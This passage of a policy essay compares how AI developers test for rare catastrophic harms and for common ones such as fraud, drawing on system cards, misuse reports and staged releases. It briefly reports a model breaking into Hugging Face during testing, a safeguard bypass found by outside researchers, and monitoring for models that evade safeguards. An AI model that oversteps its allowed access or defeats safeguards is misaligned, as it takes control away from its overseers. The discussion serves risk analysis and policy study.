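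In a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor list discrimination, job losses, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press, and write that if AI is a normal technology, "these risks become far more important than the catastrophic ones". They also complain that safety research concentrates on what models can do, and find a "striking dearth of knowledge regarding how threat actors actually use AI".

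Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if nobody knows whether its true probability is zero, but further research could settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements resolved the question. On this definition, a speculative risk is worth investigating. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project rejects the idea that one can set such risks apart and then give them low priority. For Narayanan and Kapoor, the most speculative risk is a catastrophe caused by an AI system that acts against its makers' wishes. They call the risk of bioweapons "real", but no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about them is already online.

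Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) propose a different remedy from Hadley's and Brobst's. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they want governments to strengthen defences outside the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, because those measures work whether or not an attacker used AI. They had argued in the earlier essay that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or for fraud. The 17% and 42% in the terrorism benchmark illustrate the same difficulty. A model can't check whether someone is a researcher, and if it refuses everyone who claims to be one, it will also turn away real researchers.

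### Severity and the first tests of conventional weapons

A rare disaster can deserve more attention than a common crime if it would do enough damage, and several of these writers accept this. Byman and Subrahmanian write that "small probabilities combined with catastrophic consequences justify sustained vigilance", and they recommend rigorous testing of what AI can do in chemistry and biology. Broekaert and Clarke advise governments to limit their exposure to the worst failures. Even Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin agree that counterterrorism must include attention to unlikely, high-impact attacks. They dispute how much of a limited budget should go to such attacks. Nobody can settle that from severity alone, and the probability of the worst cases is unknown.

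Developers have also begun to test some of what Brobst thinks they neglect. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company behind Claude, published *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models*, which describes new evaluations of whether models can find where people are from fragments of information and engineer drones that strike a moving target. Models could do some tasks that had previously required scarce, highly trained experts. Anthropic cited the results as a reason for safeguards on its own service, including a new classifier (a program that flags suspicious requests).

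Anthropic had also seen such misuse. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company described attempts to use Claude to develop software for conventional weapons as a new kind of abuse. Most terrorist attacks involve knives, pipe bombs and captured machine guns, not drone engineering, so these evaluations meet only part of Brobst's request.

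Outside groups have covered other parts. In a test of how chatbots respond to people planning public violence, which Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* reported, Claude did best and still refused to give actionable help in only 49 of 72 cases. The Christchurch Call Foundation and Digital Public Square are building a benchmark of conversations with simulated users who are vulnerable to radicalisation, which they describe in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*

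Fraud, the most common of the harms on Hadley's list, has gained less from this change. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on people it caught misusing Claude, has an 18-page chapter on conventional weapons, a ten-page chapter on biological misuse and a four-page chapter on scams and fraud. Page counts are a poor guide to how much work a company does, and Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases over typical ones. But choosing cases for their novelty will usually mean less attention for a harm as old and familiar as fraud.

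## The view that different harms need different evidence

People who hold this view want statistics and monitoring for harms that a developer can correct after release, and tests before release for harms that are rare and irreversible. A company may therefore be dividing the work sensibly if it tests a new model for help with pathogens but leaves scams to the staff who investigate abuse of its service. Scams are frequent, so the company can release the model, watch how scammers use it and tighten the safeguards. It can't learn about an engineered pandemic that way, because the first outbreak would already have happened.

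### Observing some harms and ruling out others

Google DeepMind has set out the position most fully in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which describes the company's plans for AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. For most risks, Shah and colleagues recommend a strategy of "observe and mitigate". The developer releases a technology in stages and looks for problems through monitoring, incident reports and bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find flaws. It then adds safeguards against the problems that have occurred. Shah and colleagues think premature rules often backfire, and they cite airline deregulation, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe.

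Shah and colleagues make an exception for "severe harm", meaning an incident that would significantly harm humanity. Their precedent is the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere. The scientists couldn't test this by detonating one, so they had to rule out the danger by calculation. Shah and colleagues leave it to society to decide exactly which harms are severe, but they exclude anything that happens regularly. A fatal crash by a self-driving car doesn't count, because human drivers regularly cause fatal crashes.

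The Frontier Model Forum gives a similar reason for applying developers' strictest procedures to only a few risks. Some harms could be instantaneous or irreversible and give little warning, so a developer might have no time to react. One of OpenAI's five criteria for selecting risks is a similar condition. OpenAI also says safeguards may be needed against "harms that have never been realized", referring to net-new risks, which a developer can't learn about from past releases. In the same document, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk. It now relies on rules against political manipulation and on investigations of people who misuse its products for influence campaigns, an approach close to observing and mitigating.

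The evidence needed also depends on whether small harms come before large ones. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, a memo based on a meeting of experts at Oxford, expect this in cybersecurity, because attackers with AI will break into weak systems before well-defended ones. Existing reporting systems will record many of these early attacks, which they call "practical evaluations" of the technology. A developer can therefore learn something about a catastrophic cyberattack from minor ones. But before a novice makes a first working pathogen, there might be no smaller harms to learn from, or only failed attempts that nobody noticed.

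### The evidence dilemma

Testing beforehand doesn't remove the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe, between acting too early and acting too late. Their example of how early measures can go wrong is rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, so the amount of training computation has become a poorer guide to what a model can do. New laws usually take years, while the best models improve significantly from month to month.

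The first edition of the same report, quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, described the danger of waiting more strongly, warning that a sudden leap in capabilities could make the harm impossible to mitigate.

As a compromise, Shah and colleagues prepare for severe harms that foreseeable improvements in AI could make possible, and postpone work on more speculative ones, such as those from a system that edits its own weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). They think safeguards will be much easier to design once researchers know how a dangerous ability arises. The compromise depends on their assumption that capabilities won't jump suddenly while computing power and research effort grow gradually. Bengio and colleagues are less confident, and say new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. If they are right, a developer who postpones work on a danger could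 have no time left to prepare for it.

Developers can also reduce the dilemma by deciding in advance which test result will trigger which safeguard. They can then hold off on a safeguard until there is evidence of danger, without waiting for someone to be harmed. OpenAI did something like this with its Astra model. On 7 August 2026, it concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it began to monitor all use of the model with tools. After further tests, OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, and said the model required stronger safeguards.

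### Expected losses and the value of a test

Two invented harms show why a test can be worth more for a rare danger than for a common one. The first is a type of fraud that costs $1 billion a year, give or take 20%. The second is a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion, and experts put its annual probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100.

The expected loss from the catastrophe, which is its cost multiplied by its probability, is between $10 million and $10 billion a year. That ranges from a hundredth of the loss from fraud to ten times that loss. The two losses are equal if the probability of the catastrophe is about 1 in 1,000.

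Whether the expected loss exceeds the loss from fraud can depend on whether we use the median or the average probability. Suppose the probability is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. The median is then about 1 in 3,200, which gives an expected loss of $316 million, well below the loss from fraud. But the average expected loss is about $1.45 billion, which is above it. Probabilities between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 account for 90% of that average.

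Now suppose that a set of safeguards would prevent the catastrophe completely, and that a perfect test would reveal its true probability. As with the virology quiz, the test is valuable only if the answer might change whether somebody buys the safeguards. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) accordingly recommends designing safety tests around the decisions they will inform. For a buyer who wants to minimise average costs, the value of the test depends on the price of the safeguards:

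| Price of safeguards per year | Best choice without the test | Value of the test per year |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | Buy | Nothing |
| $100 million | Buy | $20 million |
| $1 billion | Buy | $520 million |
| $1.45 billion | Either | $830 million |
| $5 billion | Don't buy | $220 million |
| $20 billion | Don't buy | Nothing |

Safeguards that cost $5 million are worth buying even if the probability of harm is 1 in 100,000, and at $20 billion they are too expensive even if it is 1 in 100. At $1 billion, the buyer would buy them without a test, but would cancel if a test showed that the probability was below 1 in 1,000, which has a two-in-three chance of happening. The test is worth most when the buyer would otherwise be undecided.

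A more exact figure for fraud is worth much less. If measures that halve the fraud cost $300 million a year, they are worth buying whatever the total within the range, because they save at least $400 million. The exact total matters most if the measures cost $500 million, and even then knowing it would be worth only about $25 million a year. It is more useful to know whether the measures work. A company can find out by trying them, because fraud is so common that a fall by half would soon show. If safeguards cut the risk of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 2,000, however, nobody will see the difference in a lifetime.

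Waiting for evidence could also cost more with the catastrophe than with the fraud. If the fraud doubles after a release and takes two years to bring back down, the delay costs $2 billion, while waiting for proof of the catastrophe could cost $1 trillion.

A real test can't establish the annual probability, which also depends on how many people try and whether they can get materials. It may show that a model gives novices no useful help, in which case the model adds little to the risk regardless of the other factors. Shah and colleagues typically use capability evaluations to make that argument. But if a model does help novices, a wide range of probabilities remains possible, and OpenAI already rates its newest models High for biology. For such models, the tests that could still change a decision are mostly tests of the safeguards.

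### Proportionality in testing

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to evaluate the most advanced general-purpose models for systemic risks. EU law also requires the regulator's demands to be proportionate. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) work out how this principle could apply to tests of AI models in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, an article in *Science*. Several of them work at the European Commission's AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity.

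Under the principle, a required test must be suitable, necessary and balanced. A suitable test provides enough information about the risk. It should resemble real conditions, detect meaningful changes in a model's performance, be relevant to the particular danger and follow sound measurement practice. A test is necessary if no less burdensome test would be at least as informative. Burdens include staff time, computing power and intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of the model. Whether a test is balanced depends on how likely and severe the harm is, how confident evaluators are in those estimates, and how large the company is.

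Mougan and colleagues take the example of an attacker who uses a model to find unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing tests:

- HonestCyberEval directs the model to sections of code that contain planted flaws. It is cheap, and a model that fails it is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but success is only a weak sign of danger.
- BountyBench sets a wider range of tasks under conditions closer to those of professional security researchers. It takes more work to set up and more computing power.
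- CyberGym covers many more flaws and gives statistically stronger results. It appears to be the most expensive.

A regulator could require the cheapest test first and ask for the others only if the result was worrying or unclear. Mougan and colleagues would have evaluators keep testing until they were confident enough in their risk estimate, partly because EU law also includes a precautionary principle.

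This procedure would save the most on weaker models. The cheap test would add little for Astra, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. The comparison also covers only tests for the same danger, so it doesn't show how a company should divide its spending between fraud and pathogens. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still lack methods for weighing information against burden, and that the final choice needs "normative judgment". The example with two invented harms has exact answers only because everything in it has a price.

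Testing for irreversible harms also has to continue after release. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system may acquire new tools or responsibilities after its first evaluation, which makes the earlier findings incomplete. OpenAI treats any single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get better performance from it.

### Thin monitoring and lasting losses

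If a developer leaves fraud out of its strictest tests because it plans to monitor fraud instead, someone has to do that monitoring. Bengio and colleagues report that a lack of monitoring and incident reporting makes it hard to tell how well current practices reduce risk. They also find that measures taken after release have limited effect. Even good monitoring takes time to detect a problem. By then, many businesses may rely on the model, so changing it disrupts their work, and nobody can recall an open-weight model.

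Companies also have weak incentives to look for harm, since much of it falls on people who aren't their customers and it is often hard to trace. Bengio and colleagues note that developers' safety frameworks give less emphasis to unlawful surveillance and to sexual images made without the subject's consent. Such harms could easily go untested beforehand and without proper monitoring afterwards. California and the EU have introduced requirements or guidance on incident reporting, but in 2026 it was too early to assess the effects.

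Developers can monitor models closely when they are worried enough. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new monitoring of advanced models in training and testing added about 20% to the computing cost of running them. That system looks for models gaining unauthorised access, stealing data or trying to defeat safeguards, so it wouldn't show how many people had lost money to scams.

The word "recoverable" is also misleading for many victims. A retired person who loses their savings to a scam may never earn them back. People who appear in fabricated sexual images suffer psychological and social harm, and can't make strangers delete their copies. A developer that observes and mitigates can correct its safeguards, but its evidence comes from people who have already been harmed. This may be acceptable for a useful technology if the harms are small and victims get compensation. It is harder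 to defend if the developer could have found the problem with an inexpensive test before release.

Frequent harms can also become severe by accumulating. A fraud that costs $50 billion a year does $500 billion of damage in ten years, which is within OpenAI's definition of severe harm, although no single case comes close. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) criticises the company's criteria on similar grounds, arguing that a capability can enable severe harm even if it is not measurable or net new, and even if the harm is neither instantaneous nor irremediable. Irreversibility is a good reason to test for a harm before release, but being able to reverse a harm is a poor reason to skip the test.

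### Ranges that can justify almost any spending

In the invented example, people can cite the top of the range to argue for spending $9 billion a year on preventing the catastrophe, or the bottom to argue for spending nothing. Averaging doesn't solve this. If the experts raised their highest estimate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and the probability were still spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average expected loss would rise from $1.45 billion to about $10.9 billion. If they lowered it to 1 in 1,000, the average would fall to $215 million. Whoever chooses the highest estimate, which has the least data behind it, therefore largely determines the budget.

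Narayanan and Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil*, quoted by Casper and colleagues, calls estimating the probability of a catastrophe from advanced AI "not meaningful" because there are no past data to calibrate it. But a government that declines to estimate the probability must still decide whether to pay for safeguards. If it refuses to spend $1 billion a year on safeguards that would prevent a $1 trillion loss, it is acting as if the annual probability of that loss were below 1 in 1,000.

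Caputo and colleagues accept that some estimates have "unacceptably large error bars", and recommend describing specific scenarios in those cases. They also recommend adding a safety margin to every risk rating, with a larger margin where measurement is poor. This gives developers a reason to pay for better tests, since more precise results would let them use lighter safeguards. But it also means developers may have to take expensive precautions only because a risk is poorly measured. The Frontier Model Forum tries to limit this by requiring a credible path to harm and warning developers against "becoming overly speculative", but it doesn't say how unlikely a scenario must be before developers can disregard it.

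Anyone who proposes an expensive safeguard based on a wide range of probabilities could at least say which test result would persuade them to drop it. In the example, where safeguards cost $1 billion, that result would be convincing evidence that the probability was below 1 in 1,000. If no result would change their mind, improving that decision can't be a reason to pay for more tests.

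## The view that every harm is a forecast on release day

Statistics about fraud and hacking describe what people did with earlier models. When a developer releases a new one, no criminal has used it yet, so the developer can only forecast how much fraud it will add, just as it can only forecast whether the model will help someone make a pathogen. On this view, the difference in evidence between the two kinds of harm is smallest at the most important time, when the developer decides whether to release the model and with what safeguards. If this is right, a long record of scams is no reason to leave scams out of pre-release tests.

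In risk management, an organisation usually estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, then decides whether the risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes this sequence, adapted from international standards. For a new model, the first estimate is also a forecast, because the organisation has to make it before the public has used the product.

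A model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI learned when one broke into Hugging Face during testing. But that harm came from the model's own behaviour, so it is little help in predicting how many people will misuse a model or what they will gain from it.

### From release to crime statistics

Evidence about a particular model arrives slowly. In one of the more clearly dated cases in Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, a French advertising agency ran an influence campaign that used Claude to write for about 70 fake news sites. The table lists this campaign alongside the release of Fable 5, a model from Anthropic's most capable class, and the FBI's yearly figures on internet crime.

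| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June–July 2025 | The agency creates most of its fake accounts |
| 11 September 2025 | The sites publish near-identical articles within three minutes, and Anthropic detects signs of coordination |
| December 2025 | The period covered by Anthropic's misuse report begins |
| April 2026 | The FBI publishes its figures for 2025 |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public |
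| 12 June–1 July 2026 | Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 |
| August 2026 | The period covered by the misuse report ends |
| September 2026 | Anthropic publishes the misuse report |
| Spring 2027 | The FBI's figures for 2026 are due, if it keeps to the same schedule |

The agency's campaign showed signs of coordination after six to fifteen weeks, and the public read about it a year later. Anthropic shares some findings with authorities and other companies sooner.

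The only misuse Anthropic found of its newest classes of model, Fable and Mythos, was one case of illicit distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. All the other cases involved its older Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines. This is weak evidence that Fable 5 is safe, because the public had access to the model for only about nine weeks of the nine months the report covers. A campaign as slow to surface as the agency's could have started in July and still been undetected at the end of August.

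Crime statistics are slower still. A fraud committed in January 2025 took about fifteen months to appear in the FBI's figures. Anyone cheated with the help of Fable 5 in its first months will be counted in the 2026 figures, along with people cheated before it existed. The figures for 2027, the first full calendar year after its release, should come out in spring 2028. Anthropic has already replaced Fable 5 twice, with versions 5.1 and 5.2.

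Other developers release models at a similar pace. Google announced Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026), its fourth Gemini 4 model in seven weeks by the count of 杨 (*奇袭GPT-6.2！谷歌迄今最强Gemini登场，7周内第四发，RSI时代真来了*, 2026). Google had also released models quickly earlier in the year, though mainly smaller ones. Its larger Gemini 3.5 Pro, due in June, had still not appeared by early September, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). If fraud rises in a year with this many releases, nobody can tell from the annual total which model was responsible, or whether any was.

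### How far past misuse predicts future misuse

A forecast about fraud can be less uncertain than one about a pandemic because it can draw on data from earlier models. If five successive models raised losses from one type of fraud by 2%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 8%, the average would be 5%, and a standard calculation would give a 95% range of about −2% to 12% for the sixth model. With only two earlier models, at 4% and 6%, the average would be the same, but the range would widen to about −17% to 27%. With no earlier models, no range could be calculated this way. The forecast for the sixth model may be wrong, but probably not by a factor of a thousand, the width of the experts' range for the invented catastrophe in the previous section.

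A developer can also correct a bad forecast about fraud within a year or two, while a bad one about pandemics may go unnoticed for decades. But this comparison overstates how good the fraud data are. No developer has a data series like the one in the example, because crime statistics don't show which losses are due to AI, let alone to one model.

The calculation also assumes that the sixth model resembles the first five. In spring 2026, that assumption failed for hacking. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview broadly outperformed the two-month-old Claude Opus 4.6 and was "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in software, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. *What Is Claude Mythos Preview*, a blog post by WaveSpeedAI, which sells access to AI models, reports that Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on the problems of the 2026 US mathematical olympiad, compared with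 42.3% for Opus 4.6, and 93.9% on a set of real programming faults, compared with 80.8%.

A large rise in a mathematics score may mean little to a hacker, but a forecast based on what hackers did with Opus 4.6 would have missed the main change, which was that Mythos Preview could find serious flaws that people had overlooked. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a further increase. The model rediscovered 89.6% of known software flaws in a test, compared with 78.3% for version 5.1, so it missed about half as many.

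Changes in safeguards can cause the opposite error. Before releasing Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Anthropic experimented during training with ways to weaken the model's hacking skills while improving its programming skills. It also added software to block dangerous requests. A forecaster who assumed that a model better at programming would also be better at hacking might have overestimated the danger.

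Fable 5 has stricter safeguards. Its classifiers redirect any request about hacking that they detect, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to an older model, Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, these classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, but the testers didn't try to evade them. The arrangement could also distort the record of misuse. If a hacker subscribes to Fable 5 but gets all the harmful help from Opus 4.8, an investigator could list the case under the older model.

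The release-day argument is therefore stronger for hacking than for ordinary scams. Models could write persuasive letters years ago, so better letters may change little, and past fraud is probably a fair guide to next year's. That would change if new models could run whole scams on their own and criminals no longer had to spend time on each victim. Frequent releases may make harms easier to forecast when each model is only slightly better than the last, but they also leave less time to see what people did with the earlier model.

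### Staged release as a way to gather evidence

A developer can release a model in stages, giving it to a small group first, watching what happens and then deciding whether to go further. This lets the developer check some of its forecasts of harm against actual use before most people have access.

Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026. It gave the model only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies and other organisations that defend important software. According to Amazon Web Services' *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), Amazon and Anthropic gave priority to firms and volunteer programmers whose software affects hundreds of millions of people. These users could repair their own code and share what they learned.

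By 22 May, Glasswing had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of the affected software, who had fixed only 97 of them, or 6%, according to WaveSpeedAI. This figure would have been hard to get by testing the model alone, and it matters because the harm from a model that finds flaws depends on how long those flaws stay open. Before April, forecasters had to guess how quickly maintainers could handle so many reports. WaveSpeedAI says Anthropic gave the backlog of unfixed flaws as its reason for not yet releasing the model to the public.

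Meanwhile, Anthropic tested its safeguards on Opus 4.7, a less capable model that was open to everyone. It said that lessons from "real-world deployment" would help it release stronger models later. A failed safeguard was less dangerous in this model, and its users were ordinary customers, possibly including criminals. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 with stricter safeguards and gave a small group of defenders Mythos 5, the same model with some of those safeguards removed. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this kind.

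The public stage also produced evidence. In early data, the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, which gives a rough indication of how much the safeguards disrupt ordinary work. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days to find attacks spread over many requests. Within three days, the US government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the safeguards, and it imposed export controls. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' method more than 99% of the time. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

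Google has also restricted some releases. In July, it initially offered Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and repairing software flaws, only to governments and selected partners, according to Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026). Google released Gemini 4 Argon first to a group of trusted defenders, according to Kovacs' *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (2026).

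Who is in the group determines what a developer can learn this way. Vetted defenders show what a model can do and how quickly others can respond, but they don't commit fraud, so their behaviour doesn't show how many criminals will try it or how successful they will be. To learn that, the developer needs a release stage that includes ordinary users, and even then it will learn much more about common harms than about rare ones.

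Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 2,000 would use a new model for fraud and one would use it to try to make a pathogen. If the developer first opens the model to a random 1% of users, it can expect about 20 fraudsters among them, which is enough to study their methods. There is a 99% chance that the would-be pathogen maker isn't in the group. Both harms may be forecasts on release day, which is a good reason to test for fraud beforehand, but a few weeks into a staged release the developer has some evidence about fraud and almost none about the pathogen.

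A stage also has to last long enough. A month would have been too short to catch the advertising agency's campaign, even if the agency had been among the first users. People outside the first group of users may also gain access. One criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days while looking for a way to reach an unreleased Claude model, but did not find one. Others may have reached Mythos. FeedBagel's *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research* links to a news story reporting that unauthorised users had gained access to it.

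### Why a downloadable release gives up this evidence

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't limit the model to a small group, keep the traffic for 30 days, add a classifier or suspend access. It also can't see what people do with the copies they run themselves. Its forecast on release day therefore has to cover everything that happens afterward.

The cost of a mistake can therefore depend heavily on how a model is released. A model might have a 10% chance of adding $100 million a month to fraud losses. If the developer hosts the model, notices the problem after two months and stops it, the expected loss is $20 million. If only a twentieth of users have access during those two months, and the harm is proportional, the expected loss is $1 million. If the developer publishes the weights and criminals use them for two years, the expected loss is $240 million. A developer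 could reasonably accept the first two risks and reject the third, even though its forecast is the same in all three cases.

A developer could host the model for several months first and publish the weights only if little goes wrong. This would provide some evidence, mainly about harms that the safeguards don't affect. But if the hosted version was safe because classifiers blocked dangerous requests, its record would be little evidence that a copy without them is safe. Outsiders can also remove safeguards from a downloaded model, as they had with two of the models in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark. The developer would need to test the model with its safeguards removed before publishing the weights.

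## What developers and governments test before release

Developers appear to test more for dangers with no recorded cases than for harms with good statistics, such as fraud, though what they publish allows only a rough comparison. Their tests of what a model can do mostly concern biological weapons, advanced hacking and the automation of AI research. For fraud, child safety and self-harm, they mainly check that the model responds safely.

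### The dangers that frameworks single out

OpenAI tracks model capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an equivalent policy that covers weapons and autonomous systems. The lower weapons threshold, like OpenAI's High threshold, covers models that could help novices with known chemical and biological weapons. The higher one covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new kind of these weapons. For autonomous systems, Anthropic considers whether a model could secretly act against people's wishes in high-stakes settings, and whether it could greatly accelerate research in fields such as weapons development and AI.

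Google DeepMind's framework covers similar risks, and in September 2025 the company added harmful manipulation, which is also in the EU's code of practice. Meta's February 2025 framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Unusually, though, its list of possible catastrophes included widespread economic damage from long-running scams that a model could conduct at scale.

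In June 2025, the US Commerce Department told its AI testing centre to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Nobody had recorded a biological attack that depended on AI, so "demonstrable" presumably meant that a test could reveal the risk. OpenAI uses "measurable" similarly.

Apart from scams, which are on Meta's list, the harms on these lists are mostly ones that could kill many people or disrupt whole societies. This fits both the complaint that ordinary crime gets too little attention and the view that different harms need different evidence.

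### A count from two system cards

A framework shows what a developer intends to test, but often not how. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's framework contains almost nothing about the tests themselves, so readers have to look for them in system cards. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026, two days after Anthropic published its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

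The table shows how many capability evaluations each company lists in its own assessment. Each named test counts once, whatever its size. OpenAI's ten biology tests include two that it is retiring.

| Danger | Has such harm occurred? | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests | Main treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Not an AI-enabled mass attack | 10 | 7 | Thresholds that trigger safeguards |
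| Cyberattacks | Yes, but not on the scale most feared | 8 | 4 | Tests and special safeguards |
| Automated AI research | No | 5 | Several | Thresholds |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Not with AI | None listed | None listed | Research category at OpenAI |
| Influence campaigns | Yes | None listed | 1 | Usage rules, investigations and a threshold at Anthropic |
| Fraud | Yes | None listed | None listed | Checks on responses, then monitoring |
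| Child safety | Yes | None listed | None listed | Checks on responses |
| Self-harm | Yes, though AI's part is often unclear | None listed | None listed | Checks on responses |

Fraud is better documented than any other danger in the table, yet neither company lists a test of how good its model is at fraud. This is strong evidence against the claim that developers choose what to test based on the statistics. The pattern continued in November, when Anthropic released version 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the new system card under headings that again include biological threats, cyber and malicious influence campaigns.

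Cybersecurity is the main exception, because hacking is common and developers test for it heavily. But the tests concern its most advanced forms. All eight of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests measure whether Astra can find flaws in software, exploit them, or work out how a program operates without its source code. None measures how well it writes an email that tricks someone into giving away a password. The scenarios OpenAI plans for are just as extreme, including software that spreads between computers through a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions of dollars.

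Hacking is also unusually easy to test realistically. In one test, OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used browser, while experts supervised without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version that lacked some protections, and after another 12 hours it broke into the official release. Nobody can safely test a model's help with a pathogen in this way, so the biological tests use quizzes, predictions about harmless proteins and judgements by experts.

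The number of tests is a poor measure of effort, because the attack on the browser and a 60-question quiz each count as one test. Page counts in Anthropic's card give a second rough measure. Biology and chemistry get about 16 pages and cybersecurity 14, while self-harm and eating disorders get four, child safety two and influence campaigns two. The longest safety chapter, at 49 pages, covers alignment, which here means whether the model does what people want and stays within the limits they set.

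### Checks on how a model responds

High scores are a sign of danger on capability evaluations but of good behaviour on response checks, and the two kinds of test can interfere with each other. One of OpenAI's biology quizzes tests practical knowledge that people usually gain only by working in the field. Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, below OpenAI's warning level of 80%, but it declined to answer many of the others. OpenAI counts refusals as correct to avoid underestimating a model, and this raised the score to 90%.

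In the Astra card, OpenAI checks how the model responds when people ask it to carry out harmful tasks such as fraud, and reports that it acts more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI runs more checks for young people and for users in distress. It tests responses to users under 18 in six areas, including sexual content, eating disorders and self-harm. It also simulates long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, because some problems emerge only after many messages.

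OpenAI bases many of these checks on difficult cases from real conversations, so it uses evidence from earlier models to test new ones. The checks can also help OpenAI correct a model quickly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares versions of GPT-5 from mid-August and early October 2025. The score on mental health conversations rose from 0.273 to 0.926, while the score on non-violent illegal activity, which presumably includes fraud, rose only from 0.720 to 0.800. These scores don't show how often the models failed in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose hard cases.

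Checking a model's responses about self-harm comes close to testing for the harm itself, since a dangerous reply can injure the person who reads it, so the lack of a separate capability evaluation is little evidence of neglect. Response checks reveal less about fraud, because swindlers can hide the purpose of their requests. A developer would learn more by testing whether the model can win people's trust over several weeks, perhaps with volunteers risking only play money. The lack of such a test is a real gap if the fourth view is right that fraud involving a new model is also a forecast on release day.

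### How OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI used to measure persuasion, a skill that matters for both fraud and propaganda, under its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023. It removed the category in version 2, of 15 April 2025, and did not move it to the framework's list of subjects for research. By then, some OpenAI models had reached the "medium" risk level for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*.

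Besides relying on usage rules and investigations, OpenAI promised to keep studying how persuasive its models are and how they affect users' emotional well-being. It argued that many of the problems need a society-wide response. It was therefore supporting bills in Florida and California on showing where AI-generated content comes from, and helping to run C2PA, an industry body that works on the same problem. It also said the risks did not fit its criteria for tracking.

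OpenAI didn't say which criteria persuasion failed. Severity is a more likely obstacle than measurement, because few influence campaigns could be shown to have done harm on the scale the framework requires, and the company had been rating its models' persuasion risk. Propaganda is also hard to call net new, because it was common long before 2021. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework's purpose was "to focus on catastrophic risks" and that it was only part of the company's safety work.

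Critics of the criteria could point to propaganda, which might help to start a war even though it works slowly and through many people's decisions. Investigators might never show that it was decisive. Investigations also reveal only campaigns that people have already run. Without regular published ratings, outsiders can't easily tell whether each new model is more persuasive than the last.

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it complies with new laws, including California's law on advanced AI and the EU's AI Act. The framework again lists harmful manipulation as a risk. But the capability assessment in the Astra card, published three months later, still covers only the three tracked categories. OpenAI may assess manipulation elsewhere, but readers can't use the card to compare Astra with earlier models on manipulation.

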